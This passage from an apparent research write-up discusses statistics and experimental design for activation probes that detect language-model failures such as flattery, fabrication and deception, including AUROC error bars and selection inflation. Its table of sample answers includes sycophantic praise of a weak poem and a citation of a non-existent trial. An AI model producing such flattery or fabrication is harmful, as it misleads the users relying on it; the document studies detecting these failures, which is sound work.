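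Also, the small models only read the replies, which a 70-billion-parameter model had written. Their activations, like sentence embeddings, therefore reflect how a reader represents the text. The poor transfer doesn't show that the larger model represents these kinds of deception separately.

### How many texts are enough

The uncertainty of an AUROC depends on the number of test texts. With 15 positive and 15 negative texts there are 225 pairs to compare, but each text appears in 15 of them, so one unusual text can change many comparisons. A formula that Hanley and McNeil published in 1982 takes this into account. For an AUROC of A with m positive and n negative texts, the standard error (SE) is approximately given by

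SE² = [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / mn

Here Q₁ is the chance that two random positive texts both score above the same negative one, and Q₂ is the chance that one positive text scores above two negative ones. The formula estimates them as Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A).

For A = 0.80, these are 0.667 and 0.711. With 15 texts in each group, SE² = (0.16 + 14 × 0.0267 + 14 × 0.0711)/225 ≈ 0.0068, so the standard error is about 0.08. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of A.

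| Texts per group | Standard error | 95% interval for an AUROC of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.082 | 0.64–0.96 |
| 50 | 0.045 | 0.71–0.89 |
| 200 | 0.022 | 0.76–0.84 |

A study with 15 texts per group can thus show that a probe beats guessing, but not whether it is mediocre or excellent. Comparing two sets of anchors takes more texts. If matched anchors have a true AUROC of 0.80 and generic ones 0.70, a researcher needs about 180 texts per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, assuming the errors in the two AUROC estimates are independent. Testing both probes on the same texts makes these errors correlate, and a correlation of 0.6 reduces the number needed to about 80 per group.

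The anchors are a sample too. Suppose a failure shifts embeddings by 3 standard deviations along one direction, and texts vary equally in 100 dimensions. With k anchors per group, the difference of means includes random noise in every dimension, so the separation falls from 3 to about

9 / √(9 + 200/k)

With five anchors per group, the separation is 9/7 ≈ 1.29 and the AUROC is Φ(1.29/√2) ≈ 0.82. The AUROC would be about 0.67 with one anchor per group, 0.96 with 50 and 0.98 with an unlimited number. These are typical values, and with few anchors, two equally suitable sets can give considerably different results by chance. A poor result from five anchors per group may therefore mean only that there were too few.

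Reporting the best of many anchor sets inflates the result, as with the targeted deception probes, and inflates it more in small studies. Suppose none of the sets can detect the failure, so each has a true AUROC of 0.50, and their errors are independent. The table shows the average AUROC of the best-scoring set.

| Anchor sets tried | 15 texts per group | 100 texts per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
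| 5 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 0.77 | 0.60 |

Trying ten layers with each of ten anchor sets makes 100 attempts. Picking the best would inflate the score less than picking from 100 independent attempts, because similar anchors and neighbouring layers make similar errors. Choosing the sign of a direction after seeing the results inflates the score further. With 15 texts per group, a useless direction whose sign is chosen this way scores 0.59 on average, and the best of 20 such directions averages about 0.73. Choosing the anchors, layer and sign on one set of texts and reporting the score on another avoids this inflation.

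### A design that could separate the explanations

A more decisive study would compare matched, mismatched and purely evaluative anchors on flattery, fabrication and reasoning errors. The anchors matched to each failure would serve as mismatched anchors for the other two. The purely evaluative anchors would use the same neutral tone to describe good and bad work unrelated to a model's answers, such as a careful and a careless roof repair. A separate set of pleasant and unpleasant texts would show whether valence alone gives the same results.

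Half of the faulty test answers and half of the sound ones should be warm, and the rest curt. The most informative answers are those that are warm but faulty or curt but sound.

| Failure | Faulty but curt | Sound but warm |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery of a weak poem | "No changes needed." | "I loved the opening, but the last verse drags." |
| Fabrication | "See Harlow's 1987 trial." (There was no such trial.) | "Great question! I don't know of any trials." |
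| Reasoning error | "7 × 8 = 54 tiles." | "Happy to help! 7 × 8 = 56 tiles." |

Ideally, the probed model would write all the answers itself. Researchers could generate many answers and keep a selection balanced for tone. If another model rewrote the answers instead, the probed model would again be reading text it didn't write. If balancing isn't possible, researchers can subtract a direction for tone. Radwan and colleagues' happiness axis also separated polite from impolite texts, with an AUROC of 0.793. Removing politeness from the axis lowered that AUROC to 0.560 and raised the AUROC for happiness from 0.912 to 0.988.

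Researchers would then erase the evaluative direction, recompute the probes from the anchors and repeat the tests. The next table shows the results expected under each explanation, using the numbers from the earlier worked example. The mixed case has a weaker general component and a stronger specific one (a = 1, b = 2). In the fourth case, the failures share a signal that isn't evaluative, such as uncertainty. In the last case, the probes have learned only tone.

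| Anchors | Specific | General | Mixed | Shared, not evaluative | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| Mismatched | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| Purely evaluative | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Matched, after erasure | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| Mismatched, after erasure | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.50 |

Matched anchors can rule out tone but can't separate the other four cases. In the mixed case, erasure lowers the matched anchors' score only from 0.94 to 0.92, so a small drop doesn't mean the general component is absent. Mismatched anchors are more informative. If they transfer before erasure but not after, the shared signal was evaluative. If they still transfer after erasure, the failures share something else.

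This reasoning holds only if the erasure is complete, and the nine-story axis shows that removing one direction may not be enough. Before interpreting the results, researchers should confirm that a newly trained probe can no longer separate good from bad work in new evaluative texts. They should also repeat the test after erasing a random direction, to check that the erasure itself doesn't damage the probes.

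Graded examples would add another check. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) found a direction that orders replies from rejecting to neutral to sycophantic, but a direction for agreement would order them the same way. A scale running from mild to extreme praise of the same weak poem, with no disagreement at any level, could separate sycophancy from agreement.

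A study needs about 90 faulty and 90 sound answers per failure, or 540 in total, to have an 80% chance of distinguishing the mixed case's 0.62 from guessing. Researchers should write several sets of each kind of anchor and average their results rather than report the best. They should also score the same answers with sentence embeddings as a baseline. Embeddings will probably do badly on the arithmetic errors, where the right and wrong answers differ in only one digit.
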